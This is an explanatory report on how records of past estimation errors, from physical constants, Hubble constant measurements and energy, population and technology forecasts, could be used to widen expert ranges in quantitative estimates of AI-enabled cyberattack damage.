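# Choosing a historical error record to calibrate estimates of unprecedented AI risks

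## Why would an estimate of AI risk need a record of past errors?

Quantitative estimates of AI risk put numbers on harms that artificial intelligence might cause, such as the yearly cost of AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals. Companies and regulators want these numbers to compare dangers and set limits. The estimates are usually ranges because nobody knows the true values, and nobody can check the ranges for catastrophic harms because the catastrophes have not happened. One remedy is to correct the ranges based on how wrong similar ranges turned out to be in another field, where people later learned the true values. An error record is a collection of such past estimates, with their stated uncertainty and the true values. Several fields have one, and they imply corrections of very different sizes.

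Suppose a panel of experts estimates the yearly damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks at a median of $10 billion, meaning the true figure is as likely to be above that as below it. The panel is uncertain by a factor of three, which gives a range from $3.3 billion to $30 billion. It sees a 68% chance that the truth lies in this range, as is usual for one standard error either way. A regulator allows at most a 5% chance that the damage exceeds $100 billion. If the panel's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying by three and dividing by three are equally large steps, the chance of exceeding $100 billion is 1.8%, which is within the regulator's limit.

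That 1.8% depends on how well the panel judged its own uncertainty. If experts in this position tend to be wrong by more than they expect, the real chance is higher, and some error records imply corrections large enough to raise it above 5%. The figures here are invented, but the regulator's position is realistic. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's Senate Bill 53 already defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of $1 billion in damage.

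### How experts arrive at such a range

Jackson and colleagues' paper, written after a workshop with 22 specialists, compares two leading proposals for modelling AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) is the one closest to the panel's estimate. Its method grew out of nuclear risk analysis. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined them.

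Murray and colleagues begin with scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a kind of attack. They calculate a scenario's yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To use made-up numbers, if 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $2 million, the yearly damage is $200 million.

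The chance of success has to be broken down further. In a ransomware attack on a small business, the gang has to run its own code on the victim's machines (best guess 50%, range 20% to 90%), gain administrator rights (70%, range 25% to 90%) and collect files worth a ransom (90%, range 75% to 95%). Every step has to work, so the probabilities multiply, and these three best guesses alone give about 32%. Where an attacker has alternative routes, the model computes the chance that at least one works. For example, two independent routes with chances of 30% and 40% give 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. The team marked each of the three ransomware estimates with a warning that its source material is weak.

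Those figures describe attackers without AI. To add AI, the researchers ask experts what each figure would be if attackers had an AI model and a given benchmark task were the hardest it could reliably solve. For each figure, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, then answer again.

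The team then turns each answer into a curve. For probabilities it uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves defined between 0 and 1. For quantities such as ransom payments it uses a relative of the Beta called the PERT distribution, which is set by a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, so a payment between $10,000 and $90,000, most likely $20,000, has a mean of $30,000.

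The last stage is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert, draws one value from each of that expert's curves, calculates the yearly damage, and repeats the process many times. The results form a distribution, from which an analyst can read a median, a range, or the chance of exceeding a threshold. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) also describes this use. A figure like 1.8% would come from this distribution.

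The simulated range can't reflect uncertainty any better than the experts' answers it is built from, and two design choices probably make it narrower. Murray and colleagues like the Beta family partly because its curves have fixed endpoints, which rule out impossible values. But fixed endpoints also give zero probability to anything the expert failed to imagine. Shlyakhter (1994) objected to bounded curves for that reason in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, having found that outcomes beyond the expected range were not uncommon in the data he studied. The ranges also cover only the experts' uncertainty about average damage, not the variation from year to year. Murray and colleagues accept that the method therefore probably understates risks in which a few extreme cases cause most of the harm.

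Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts made AI-related estimates for all nine. Uncertainty about total damage grew in almost every scenario as the assumed AI became more capable. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts' distributions grew longer tails as capability rose, while the simulated experts' distributions showed no clear pattern. The instructions to the simulated experts include the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident," which is a kind of correction, but one with no figure attached and no record of past errors to support it. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet.

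### The missing test

Flood modelers can check their predictions against flood records. Jackson and colleagues report that this standard test of a risk model is not available for catastrophic AI risk. The events have not occurred, and near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Even in cybersecurity, which has more data than the other areas, sources differ so much on damage that it is hard to check a model's predictions against past years. Nobody can show that an untested model is valid, and waiting for the outcomes that would test it defeats the purpose of estimating the risk in advance.

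Other checks can partly substitute for a record of past errors. An analyst can vary one input and see whether the answer moves, which shows where an error would matter but not whether there is one. Researchers can test a single step in the estimate with an uplift study, an experiment that compares people working with and without an AI model. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such studies begin. They also point out that a model forecasting a tenfold rise in damage would be in doubt if real damage stayed flat, a check that is useful for ordinary cybercrime.

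Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Murray and colleagues planted false values for three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and warned a cybersecurity expert that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three. For the step of running code on the victim's machines, the team's best guess was 50%, the planted value was 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. So the expert and the team hold similar views of ransomware, but those views may still be wrong. The team concedes that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

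An article in Issues in Science and Technology contrasts two groups of experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political experts whose confidence should be discounted, while Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied weather forecasters who know how much they know. Outsiders cannot tell which kind they are dealing with unless experts state their confidence and someone compares it with what happens. The AI panel has stated a range, but the comparison has to come from somewhere else.

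### What a record can show

Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a forecaster gives ten ranges and claims 80% confidence in each, about eight should contain the truth. Two misses would be fine, but five would suggest overconfidence. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, note that people's 90% ranges sometimes contain the truth only half the time. In three experiments, they found that people judged fairly well how much things such as commuting times vary, but didn't widen their estimates enough to account for their own ignorance. The participants knew that they lacked knowledge but not how to adjust for it, so telling a panel to be humble may not achieve much.

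A count of surprises doesn't measure how large each one was. To measure that, Shlyakhter used the normalised error, *x*, which is the distance between the old estimate and the later accepted value, divided by the old standard error. In 1961 the recommended mass of the electron was 0.510976 MeV, with a standard error of 0.000007. The 1990 value was 0.510999, so *x* = 3.3. If errors followed a bell curve, the chance of a miss at least that large would be about one in a thousand.

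For an estimate with a factor attached, the same calculation is done on logarithms, so *x* is the logarithm of truth over estimate divided by the logarithm of the factor. If the damage in the panel's case turned out to be $90 billion, nine times the median, *x* would be 2, because nine is three times three. The regulator's limit of $100 billion is at *x* = 2.1. Normalised errors put a measurement of the electron and an estimate of cybercrime damage on the same scale, so the question about the limit becomes how often, in some record of past estimates, the truth exceeded the estimate by a normalised error of more than 2.1.

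A list of normalised errors can show whether past estimates were biased or had ranges that were too narrow. If five old estimates had errors of −3, +2, −2, +4 and −1, the errors average zero, so the estimators did not lean in either direction. But the typical miss (the square root of the average squared error) is 2.6, where well-judged standard errors would give about 1, so the ranges need to be about 2.6 times as wide. If the errors were instead +2, +3, +1, +2 and +2, the estimators were too low every time. Moving each estimate up by two standard errors corrects this bias and leaves misses of 0, +1, −1, 0 and 0, which the stated ranges cover comfortably. On the panel's logarithmic scale, a shift of one standard error turns a median of $10 billion into $30 billion.

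Widening an estimate's range does not fix the cause of the error when the model omits the mechanism that does the damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have this gap. Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term to allow for unlisted routes to harm, but they set theirs to zero for simplicity. Their scenarios also favour attacks that have been common in the past, so they would probably exclude an AI agent spreading a new kind of worm through self-driving cars. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current models may work only as lower bounds. A lower bound can help in ranking defences, but a regulator who wants assurance that damage stays under a limit needs an upper bound.

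An error record contains some failures of this kind if its compiler kept them in. Shlyakhter excluded from the measurement data every error at least ten times the stated standard error, to remove outright mistakes. That is reasonable for a study of ordinary overconfidence, but anyone who borrows the resulting correction is using one calculated without the worst misses.

### Ranges, single probabilities and base rates

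Much of the public discussion of AI risk concerns a different kind of estimate, the probability of a single event. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The reported interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the panel's average. It can't be checked against later events, because the harm will either happen or not, and neither outcome would show that 21.5% was wrong. The researchers say that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

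Checking probabilities requires many of them, because the test is whether about a fifth of all the events that forecasters rated at 20% occur. According to the abstract in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), a 1981 review funded by the US Office of Naval Research treated such discrete events as a separate class of calibration task and found weather forecasters quite well calibrated on them. Probabilities also need a different correction from ranges. If events rated at 20% occurred 30% of the time, the correction is to replace 20% with 30%, since there is no range to widen. Pooled forecasts often need to move away from 50% instead, because averaging many opinions tends to leave the result too close to it. Analysts call this correction extremizing. The wrong kind of correction can be worse than none, because extremizing the panel's 1.8% would make it smaller, while widening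 the range behind it would make it larger.

An error record also differs from a base rate, which is how often an event happened within some set of past cases, such as the share of ransomware attacks that succeeded. Murray and colleagues rely heavily on base rates to describe crime without AI. An error record measures how accurate people's past estimates were. For floods, the base rate would be how often the river topped its banks, and the error record would be how often the water level fell inside the range that hydrologists had given. A catastrophe that has never happened has no useful base rate, but people have long estimated other unknown quantities, and their recorded errors can be used to correct estimates of its risk.

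The idea has precedents. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, notes that weather, population and economic forecasters commonly build their ranges from past errors, on the assumption that future errors will follow the same distribution. Those forecasters mostly borrow from their own field. An AI panel has to borrow from somebody else's, which strains the assumption a good deal further and raises the old philosophical puzzle of which past cases a new case belongs with. Five records are the main candidates:

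- Physicists have published measured values with standard errors for over a century, and later, more precise experiments show how far off the earlier ones were.
- Energy, population and technology forecasters have issued projections for years that have since gone by, some of them with high and low variants.
- Predictions of AI milestones come closest in subject, since they concern what AI systems would be able to do and when.
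- Geopolitical forecasting tournaments have collected large numbers of probabilities for events that mostly resolve within months.
- Engineers have estimated the chances of rare disasters such as reactor accidents, which resemble an AI catastrophe in kind but supply very few outcomes to check against.

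## How wrong have scientists been about the errors in their own measurements?

Physicists' error bars have quite often missed the right answer, even though physicists have better conditions for judging their own errors than almost anyone else. The speed of light, for example, is the same every time someone measures it, and the people measuring it are trained in error analysis. Later experiments usually settle the value to many more decimal places, so anyone can check the error bars in the old papers.

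Youden recalled in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their values almost always differed by a large multiple of the error that either had calculated. The calculated errors often reflected only the scatter in one laboratory's readings, so they missed systematic errors, which shift every reading the same way and leave the scatter unchanged.

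### Physical constants and the surprise index

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) compared older published values of physical constants with the best modern ones. The constants included the speed of light, Planck's constant, the charge and mass of the electron, and Avogadro's number (the number of particles in a mole of a substance). Some of the older figures were "recommended values", which reviewers assemble from the available experiments and whose error bars should allow for every source of error.

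*Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (CCSP, 2008), a draft chapter from the US Climate Change Science Program, reports that for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the error bar on the recommended value for the speed of light did not include today's figure. The other constants on the list had similar histories. The speed of light alone would be weak evidence, because a bar of one standard error should miss about a third of the time and recommendations made a few years apart are hardly independent of each other. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) plots the recommended values of Planck's constant from 1941 onwards. They converge, but with several jumps larger than the stated errors, some of them in recent decades.

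A more useful summary is the surprise index, the share of true values that fall outside a 98% range, which should be 2%. According to Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, Henrion and Fischhoff found that the true value fell outside the range for 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven smaller sets, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Those sets held only 14 to 40 estimates each, so the 57% is based on 40 estimates at most.

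Psychologists had already found the same fault in the laboratory. They asked volunteers for probability distributions over quantities such as the distance between two places, and the surprise index was between 5% and 50%. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it 20% to 40% of the time. The physicists' data sets cover nearly the same span as the volunteers', although the largest physics set, which deserves the most weight, is near the better-calibrated end.

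### Old values paired with new ones

Shlyakhter built a larger, similar record. For each quantity he took the earliest and most recent measurements, treated the recent one as the truth, and calculated the normalised error *x*, which was 3.3 for the electron mass. So that the recent value would be close enough to the truth, he kept only pairs in which its standard error was at most a quarter of the earlier value's. That left 79 pairs for the masses and lifetimes of elementary particles, 185 for the magnetic moments of atomic nuclei, and 76 for neutron scattering lengths, which describe how nuclei deflect neutrons.

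Depending on the data set, 15% to 30% of the old values were wrong by more than two standard errors, compared with about 5% if errors followed a bell curve. About 5% were wrong by more than four standard errors, roughly 700 times the bell curve's rate.

A stretched bell curve doesn't fit the data very well. If it is wide enough to put 5% of cases beyond four standard errors, it also puts about a third of them beyond two, which is more than in any of the three sets. Shlyakhter tested a stretched bell curve on the combined data and rejected it. Fitting the data takes a curve that is moderately wide in the middle and has long tails.

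Shlyakhter assumed that scientists understate their errors by different amounts. Let *t* be the ratio of the real standard error to the stated one, so a well-judged estimate has *t* = 1. He assumed that *t* varies randomly from estimate to estimate, following the upper half of a bell curve centred on 1. The overconfidence parameter *u* is the width of that half-curve. If *u* = 0, every stated error is right and measurement errors follow the ordinary bell curve. If *u* = 1, the real error is on average about 1.8 times the stated one, and in about a third of cases it is more than twice as large.

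For *u* of at least 1 and *x* of at least 3, the chance of an error larger than *x* in either direction is approximately

S(*x*) = exp(−*x* / (0.7*u* + 0.6)).

With *u* = 1 and *x* = 4, this gives 4.6%, close to the 5% in the data, and Shlyakhter concluded that *u* near 1 fits physical measurements best. A 95% range then has to extend 3.8 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. The same curve puts about 19% of true values outside a nominal 98% range, compared with Henrion and Fischhoff's median of 14% and the 7% in their largest set. So even within physics, the size of the correction depends on which compilation one uses.

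One of Shlyakhter's data sets came from outside the research laboratory. The Feed Materials Production Center at Fernald, Ohio, made uranium metal for the US weapons programme until 1989, and lawyers later asked for repeat measurements of uranium in the surrounding soil to see whether the originals would stand up in court. About 200 pairs of measurements on the same samples, covering three uranium isotopes, gave much the same distribution of errors as the nuclear physics data. These data are useful because routine measurements like these are not normally checked. However, Shlyakhter divided the difference within each pair by the original's standard error alone, so if the repeats were no more precise than the originals, this method attributes errors in both to the originals.

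### The misses beyond ten standard errors

Excluding every pair with *x* of 10 or more matters a good deal for anyone interested in catastrophes. Shlyakhter reported that his results were stable when he varied the cutoff. But an exponential curve fitted to the remaining data implies that errors beyond ten standard errors are very rare (fewer than one in 2,000 with *u* = 1), and those data can't test this because they include no errors that large.

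Bailey (2016) collected a far larger record in *Not Normal* and did not try to remove bad results. It holds about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories, with at least five independent measurements of each quantity. Bailey compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity instead of treating one measurement as the truth. He divided the gap between the two by their combined standard error, which is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If two laboratories report 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4, the combined error is 5 and they disagree by 4 standard errors.

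| Share of cases beyond | 2 standard errors | 5 standard errors | 10 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically none |
| Shlyakhter's curve, *u* = 1 | about 25% | about 2% | under 0.05% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |

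The last five rows are from Bailey, whose method is not identical to Shlyakhter's, so small differences between these rows and Shlyakhter's curve are not meaningful. The rows and the curve roughly agree at two standard errors, and they still agree at five for particle physics and medicine. They diverge at ten, where disagreements between measurements of the physical constants are more than fifty times as common as the curve with *u* = 1 implies.

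The reason is the shape of the tail. On Shlyakhter's curve with *u* = 1, each further standard error roughly halves the chance of a miss, so going from five to ten makes misses tens of times rarer. Bailey's data fit the Student's *t* family, whose tails follow a power law, so the chance of a miss falls by a fixed factor each time the number of standard errors doubles. For the constants, going from five to ten makes misses less than three times rarer. Bailey notes that the earlier studies that found exponential tails had all excluded some of their measurements. The largest excluded the 20% of data that disagreed most.

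The difference between the two curves hardly matters for the cyberattack panel, because they are close together at the panel's limit, 2.1 standard errors above the median. It would matter a lot to a regulator asking about damage a thousand times the median, which is 6.3 standard errors above it.

Bailey also found that researchers judge the typical size of their errors fairly well. When the physics data are converted from pairs to single measurements, the middle of the distribution is, if anything, slightly narrower than the stated errors imply. Nearly all of the miscalibration is in the tails, whereas the volunteers' middle ranges were also too narrow. Widening every stated error by the same factor would fix neither the middle nor the far tail of Bailey's data.

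Old or careless work does not seem to explain the long tails. Dropping everything from before 2000 made little difference in most fields, and the seven constants, though important, have some of the heaviest tails in the collection. Much of the constants' tail comes from Newton's gravitational constant, *G*. The tail shrinks when Bailey leaves *G* out, but it stays far from a bell curve. *Why outliers are good for science* (Bailey, 2018) reports that 35% of the differences between measurements of *G* and its official value exceed two standard errors, 17% exceed five, and one reaches 65. NIST, the US measurement institute, still listed disagreement among sixteen experiments on *G* when it described the 2018 set of recommended constants.

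Some readers of Hanson's blog suspected that journals prefer odd results, which would make accurate error bars look too narrow. Hanson answered that nearly all studies in this kind of physics get published. Bailey gave a stronger answer, which is that if errors followed a bell curve, journals would have to reject millions of studies for each false result at five standard errors that they published.

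### A record without a settled answer

Cosmologists have recently done the same analysis for the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. In *Hubble tensions*, López-Corredoira (2022) concluded that at least 15% to 20% of 163 measurements from 1976 to 2019 had error bars that were too small. He also derived a correction, in which a deviation of *x* stated errors occurs about as often as one of 0.83*x*^0.62 would under a bell curve, so a claimed discrepancy of 6 standard errors is equivalent to one of about 2.5.

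The correction is meant for a current dispute over how fast the universe is expanding. Measurements based on exploding stars give a faster rate than those based on the radiation left over from the early universe, and one prominent team put the discrepancy at 4.4 standard errors. López-Corredoira's formula reduces that to about 2.1, which is weak evidence for new physics. López-Corredoira (2024) adds in *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* that newer measurements with the James Webb Space Telescope found no conflict. *The Hubble Tension Survey* (2023), which covers measurements from 2012 to 2022, also finds that the error bars are too small but still treats the discrepancy as increasingly evident.

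Nobody knows the true value of the Hubble constant yet. López-Corredoira compared each result with the weighted average of all of them, assuming that the standard model of cosmology is correct. If it isn't, the two methods may disagree for a real physical reason, and he may be counting some of that real difference as overconfidence. The electron mass data don't have this problem, which is a strong reason to prefer the older physics data to this more recent set.

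### Why careful measurements go wrong

When physicists found the cause of a large miss, it was usually something they had left out of their model of the experiment. The measurement of *G* that was 65 standard errors out came from Germany's national measurement institute in 1996. The team could not explain the discrepancy at the time, and it took eight years to trace the probable cause to the electrical behaviour of a new component. At NIST, a ring that held samples in place slipped slowly for decades and spoiled a series of nuclear lifetime measurements. Physicists at CERN, near Geneva, found variations in their beam energy that matched the local train timetable, because current from the railway was leaking through the accelerator.

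Bailey explains the long tails by how researchers look for hidden errors. They change the apparatus, the temperature or the operator and see whether the result moves. Checks are more likely to expose larger errors, unless the same fault affects the checks too. In his model, each truly independent check thins the tail, and tails as heavy as the observed ones imply that most measurements get very few such checks.

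Measurements that share a fault can agree with each other and still be wrong, as happened with Robert Millikan's measurements of the electron's charge. His 1913 value was 15 times as precise as earlier ones, and for a decade he and his students published results that agreed with it. From 1928 onwards, physicists using a new X-ray method began to get a different answer. By 1936 they had found that Millikan had used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. His value for the charge was off by only 0.6%, but that was three times his standard error. Henrion and Fischhoff give a second case, a number describing a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differ from the average of those six by about seven standard errors.

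Bailey finds signs of this across physics, where measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart. He therefore treats the tail heaviness estimated from past consistency as only a lower bound. The same caution applies to Shlyakhter's pairs, since an old value and a new one can share an undiscovered mistake.

### Can an AI panel borrow from physicists?

The best argument for using this record is that AI risk models could go wrong for the same reason the physicists did. The physicists' otherwise careful models left out things like railway currents and slipping rings, and an AI risk model that makes no allowance for unlisted routes to harm could fail in the same way. The record is also very large, and nobody disputes the answers for most of the constants. No other candidate has both of these last two advantages.

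The arguments against using this record are mostly about what physicists were estimating. The electron's mass doesn't change while they measure it, but criminals change their methods, often in response to whatever defenders have just learned to stop. Estimates don't affect the electron's mass either, but a widely read estimate of $10 billion in damage might prompt companies to spend more on security, so that the estimate turns out too high partly because people believed it. Physicists can also repeat an experiment and change one thing at a time. The panel can't do that with a catastrophe, so its estimates should have longer tails than physicists' estimates if Bailey's account of what causes long tails is right.

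Most of these differences suggest that an AI panel will be more overconfident than physicists, so *u* = 1 looks like a minimum for the correction. Shlyakhter's own population and energy projections, which concern human behaviour, gave values of about 3. But the minimum is a judgement, because one difference points the other way. Physicists compete to be precise. A new measurement in nuclear or particle physics is typically about twice as precise as the best one before it, and Bailey suspects that such rapid improvement lengthens the tails. A panel that admits to being uncertain by a factor of three is under less pressure to be precise.

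Physicists can also use narrow error bars more safely than a regulator can. Grégis describes a long argument among the compilers of the constants over whether a stated uncertainty should favour safety or precision. Important figures in the field defended precision, arguing that science corrects its errors over time. In the discussion on Hanson's blog, Perry Metzger made the related objection that widening error bars on a "gut feel" throws away information about where the truth probably lies. Hanson replied that physicists who can see their record of overconfidence and don't widen their error bars are choosing to stay biased. Metzger's objection has some force for a constant of nature, which another laboratory will soon measure again, but much less for a limit on catastrophic damage, where the correction would come after the harm.

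Shlyakhter wanted others to borrow his correction, and in his companion chapter he proposed it for unlikely events with grave consequences, such as an extreme rise in sea level. He also admitted that the available records are usually "only partially relevant" and advised choosing the one most like the problem at hand. Bailey's data provide a small test of how similar the record needs to be. When six leading national laboratories compared standards for quantities such as mass, length and voltage, their results had the lightest tails in the collection, with about 0.1% expected to be more than five standard errors out. The same laboratories' measurements of chemical contents, such as the mercury in salmon, had tails about as heavy as those in nuclear physics.

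## How wrong have energy, population and technology projections been?

Projections of population and energy use depend on what people will do, as cybercrime damage does. They have been much further off than physical measurements, relative to their stated ranges. Shlyakhter found a *u* of about 3 for them, based on two sets of old projections.

### Population in 1985 and energy in 1990

In 1973 the United Nations projected the 1985 population of 164 countries, with a low, a medium and a high figure for each. Shlyakhter and his colleague Kammen compared these projections with the actual populations and kept the 114 countries with a normalised error below ten. For energy, Shlyakhter took projections for 1990 from the 1983, 1985 and 1987 editions of the *Annual Energy Outlook*, which the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes each year. Each edition covered about 180 sectors that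 produce or consume energy.

A curve with *u* = 3 fits the population errors, and one with *u* = 3.4 fits the energy errors. With *u* = 3, about 70% of outcomes fall outside the range between the low and high projections, and more than a fifth are at least four standard errors from the middle projection. To contain the true value 95% of the time, a range would have to extend about eight standard errors each way, compared with 3.8 for physical measurements. Projections for the 37 industrialised countries produced almost as many surprises as those for the rest, even though industrialised countries generally have more reliable data.

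These results depend on an assumption, because the forecasters didn't state how likely the true value was to fall between their low and high figures. Shlyakhter treated each pair as a 68% range, or one standard error either side of the projection. Suppose the projection for a country was 10 million, with a low figure of 9.5 million and a high figure of 10.5 million, and the population turned out to be 11 million. Shlyakhter's assumption gives a standard error of 0.5 million and an *x* of 2. If the forecasters thought the range had a 95% chance of containing the true value, the standard error is about 0.26 million and *x* is 3.9, so they look worse.

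The ranges would look better calibrated if we assumed the forecasters had less confidence in them, but they would be well calibrated only if the forecasters had expected about 70% of them to miss.

Shorter horizons did not improve calibration. The 1987 projections for 1990 were somewhat more accurate than the 1983 ones, but the EIA had also narrowed its ranges, so the normalised errors had much the same distribution in all three editions. Projections for broad parts of the economy, where errors in single sectors might have cancelled out, were no better calibrated. An estimate of next year's AI damage may therefore need as much correction as an estimate for ten years ahead.

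The excluded cases are a bigger problem here than in physics. The limit of ten standard errors removed 50 of the 164 countries, or 30%. A conference version of the work, *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, gives the number as 31 and attributes some of the extreme errors to unexpected migration. Shlyakhter regarded these as cases where the forecasters had used the wrong model. He also dropped about a quarter of the energy series as too extreme. The curve with *u* = 3 puts only about 2.5% of outcomes beyond ten standard errors, but the actual share for population was 19% or 30%, depending on which version of the paper is right.

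Some of these errors may look extreme only because the low and high figures were nearly the same, which would make *x* very large even for a modest miss. Still, a *u* of 3 describes only the projections whose errors were not extreme.

### Replacing the forecasters' ranges

Later researchers tested whether past errors could produce better ranges than the forecasters' own. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, used the same EIA publication and followed 18 quantities, including oil prices, coal production and electricity sales. Their method first groups the percentage errors of old forecasts by how many years ahead each forecast was made. If five-year forecasts of a quantity have typically been wrong by 20%, a new five-year forecast of it gets a range based on that 20%, however accurate the forecasters expect it to be.

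Kaack and colleagues built their ranges from the record up to 2002 and tested them on the editions from 2003 to 2014. In the same test, the span between the EIA's own highest and lowest scenarios contained, on average, only 14% of the actual values. The share in Shlyakhter's data for the 1980s would be similar, about a fifth, if all the energy series he excluded counted as misses.

A bell curve centred on the EIA's main projection, with its width taken from past errors, scored better than the scenarios for nearly all 18 quantities. It was the best of the four methods tested for nine of the 18. A forecast scores better if it is narrow and puts most of its probability near the outcome, so very wide ranges would not have scored this well.

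This is good evidence that the size of past errors can predict the size of future ones, at least within one field and one agency. The direction of past errors was much less useful. When the researchers shifted each projection by its typical past error, it usually became less accurate, except for projections of coal production and residential energy use. The EIA's projections of coal prices were too high for many years and then too low for many years, so lowering them based on the earlier errors would have made the later errors larger.

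Kaack and colleagues' success with a bell curve can be reconciled with Shlyakhter's finding that bell curves badly understate large errors. Shlyakhter took the curve's width from the forecasters' ranges. Kaack and colleagues took it from the errors themselves, which removes most of the overconfidence before the test begins, and their score depends mainly on ordinary years. They warn that a bell curve might still understate extreme events. They had at most 31 past errors for any horizon, falling to 19 for forecasts 12 years ahead, which is too few to show how often a one-in-a-hundred miss occurs.

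The same approach works for technology costs. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), by Nagy and colleagues, derived its error ranges from retrospective forecasts of 62 technologies. Using data up to 2009, it projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11). The uncertainty grows from a factor of two to a factor of about five in ten years. These ranges show the typical error and are not confidence limits, so larger misses should be common.

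### Experts who did state probabilities

The EIA never attached probabilities to its scenarios, so critics can say that Shlyakhter and Kaack's team judged it by a standard it had not claimed to meet. The experts studied in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) can't be defended this way, because they gave probability ranges for the future costs of energy technologies, much as a panel on AI risk gives ranges for cyberattack damage. The researchers compared the experts' answers with actual 2019 costs for six technologies.

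They also produced forecasts from simple models, using only data from before each forecast date. Some used Moore's law, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each year, and others used Wright's law, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, explains that the comparison looked at most ten years ahead and used ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the truth 90% of the time. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. For 2030, when costs are not yet known, the experts' ranges are again generally narrower than the models'.

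For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both methods were also higher than the actual costs. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change in the energy sector, driven by policy, markets and social pressure. They caution that the result may not hold elsewhere, because the six technologies are related and the period is short. The data may therefore contain only one or two independent surprises.

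Experts may do better when asked to describe a technology than when asked to forecast its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customising they need. They then used past data on technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs would fall. In a retrospective test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. A panel on AI risk could similarly ask experts to describe the threat and use a record of similar cases to set the width of the range, but finding those cases would be difficult.

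### Errors that lean in opposite directions

Solar power is the best-known example of forecasters expecting too little progress. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), energy modellers assumed that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year, but they actually fell by about 15%. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

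Large construction projects, by contrast, have cost more than planned. *Radical transformation pathway towards sustainable electricity via evolutionary steps* cites figures from Sovacool and colleagues, who found average cost overruns of 117% for nuclear reactors, 71% for hydropower plants, 13% for other thermal power plants, 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar. An overrun compares one project's budget with its final cost, so it isn't the same kind of error as a wrong forecast of a technology's average cost. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture.

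Cutting every cost forecast because solar panel forecasts were too high would leave a reactor budget far too low. Even if we knew that AI would improve faster than expected, we wouldn't know whether to raise or lower an estimate of cyberattack damage, because better AI also helps defenders. This record therefore supports widening the AI panel's range but gives little reason to move its median of $10 billion.

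### Did the predicted technologies arrive?

Other studies score predictions that a technology will exist by some date. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 2000 about 2010 would succeed if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. The forecasts they studied were too early about as often as they were too late. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

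A study published in 2002 by Albright, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, looked at 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967 to appear by 2000. A panel of technologists judged which had done so. For Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, ten senior US Army scientists assessed 81 forecasts about 2020 that writers had made in the 1990s, one of them in a novel. Kott and Perconti restated the overall result in 2025 for the NATO Defense College, in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*

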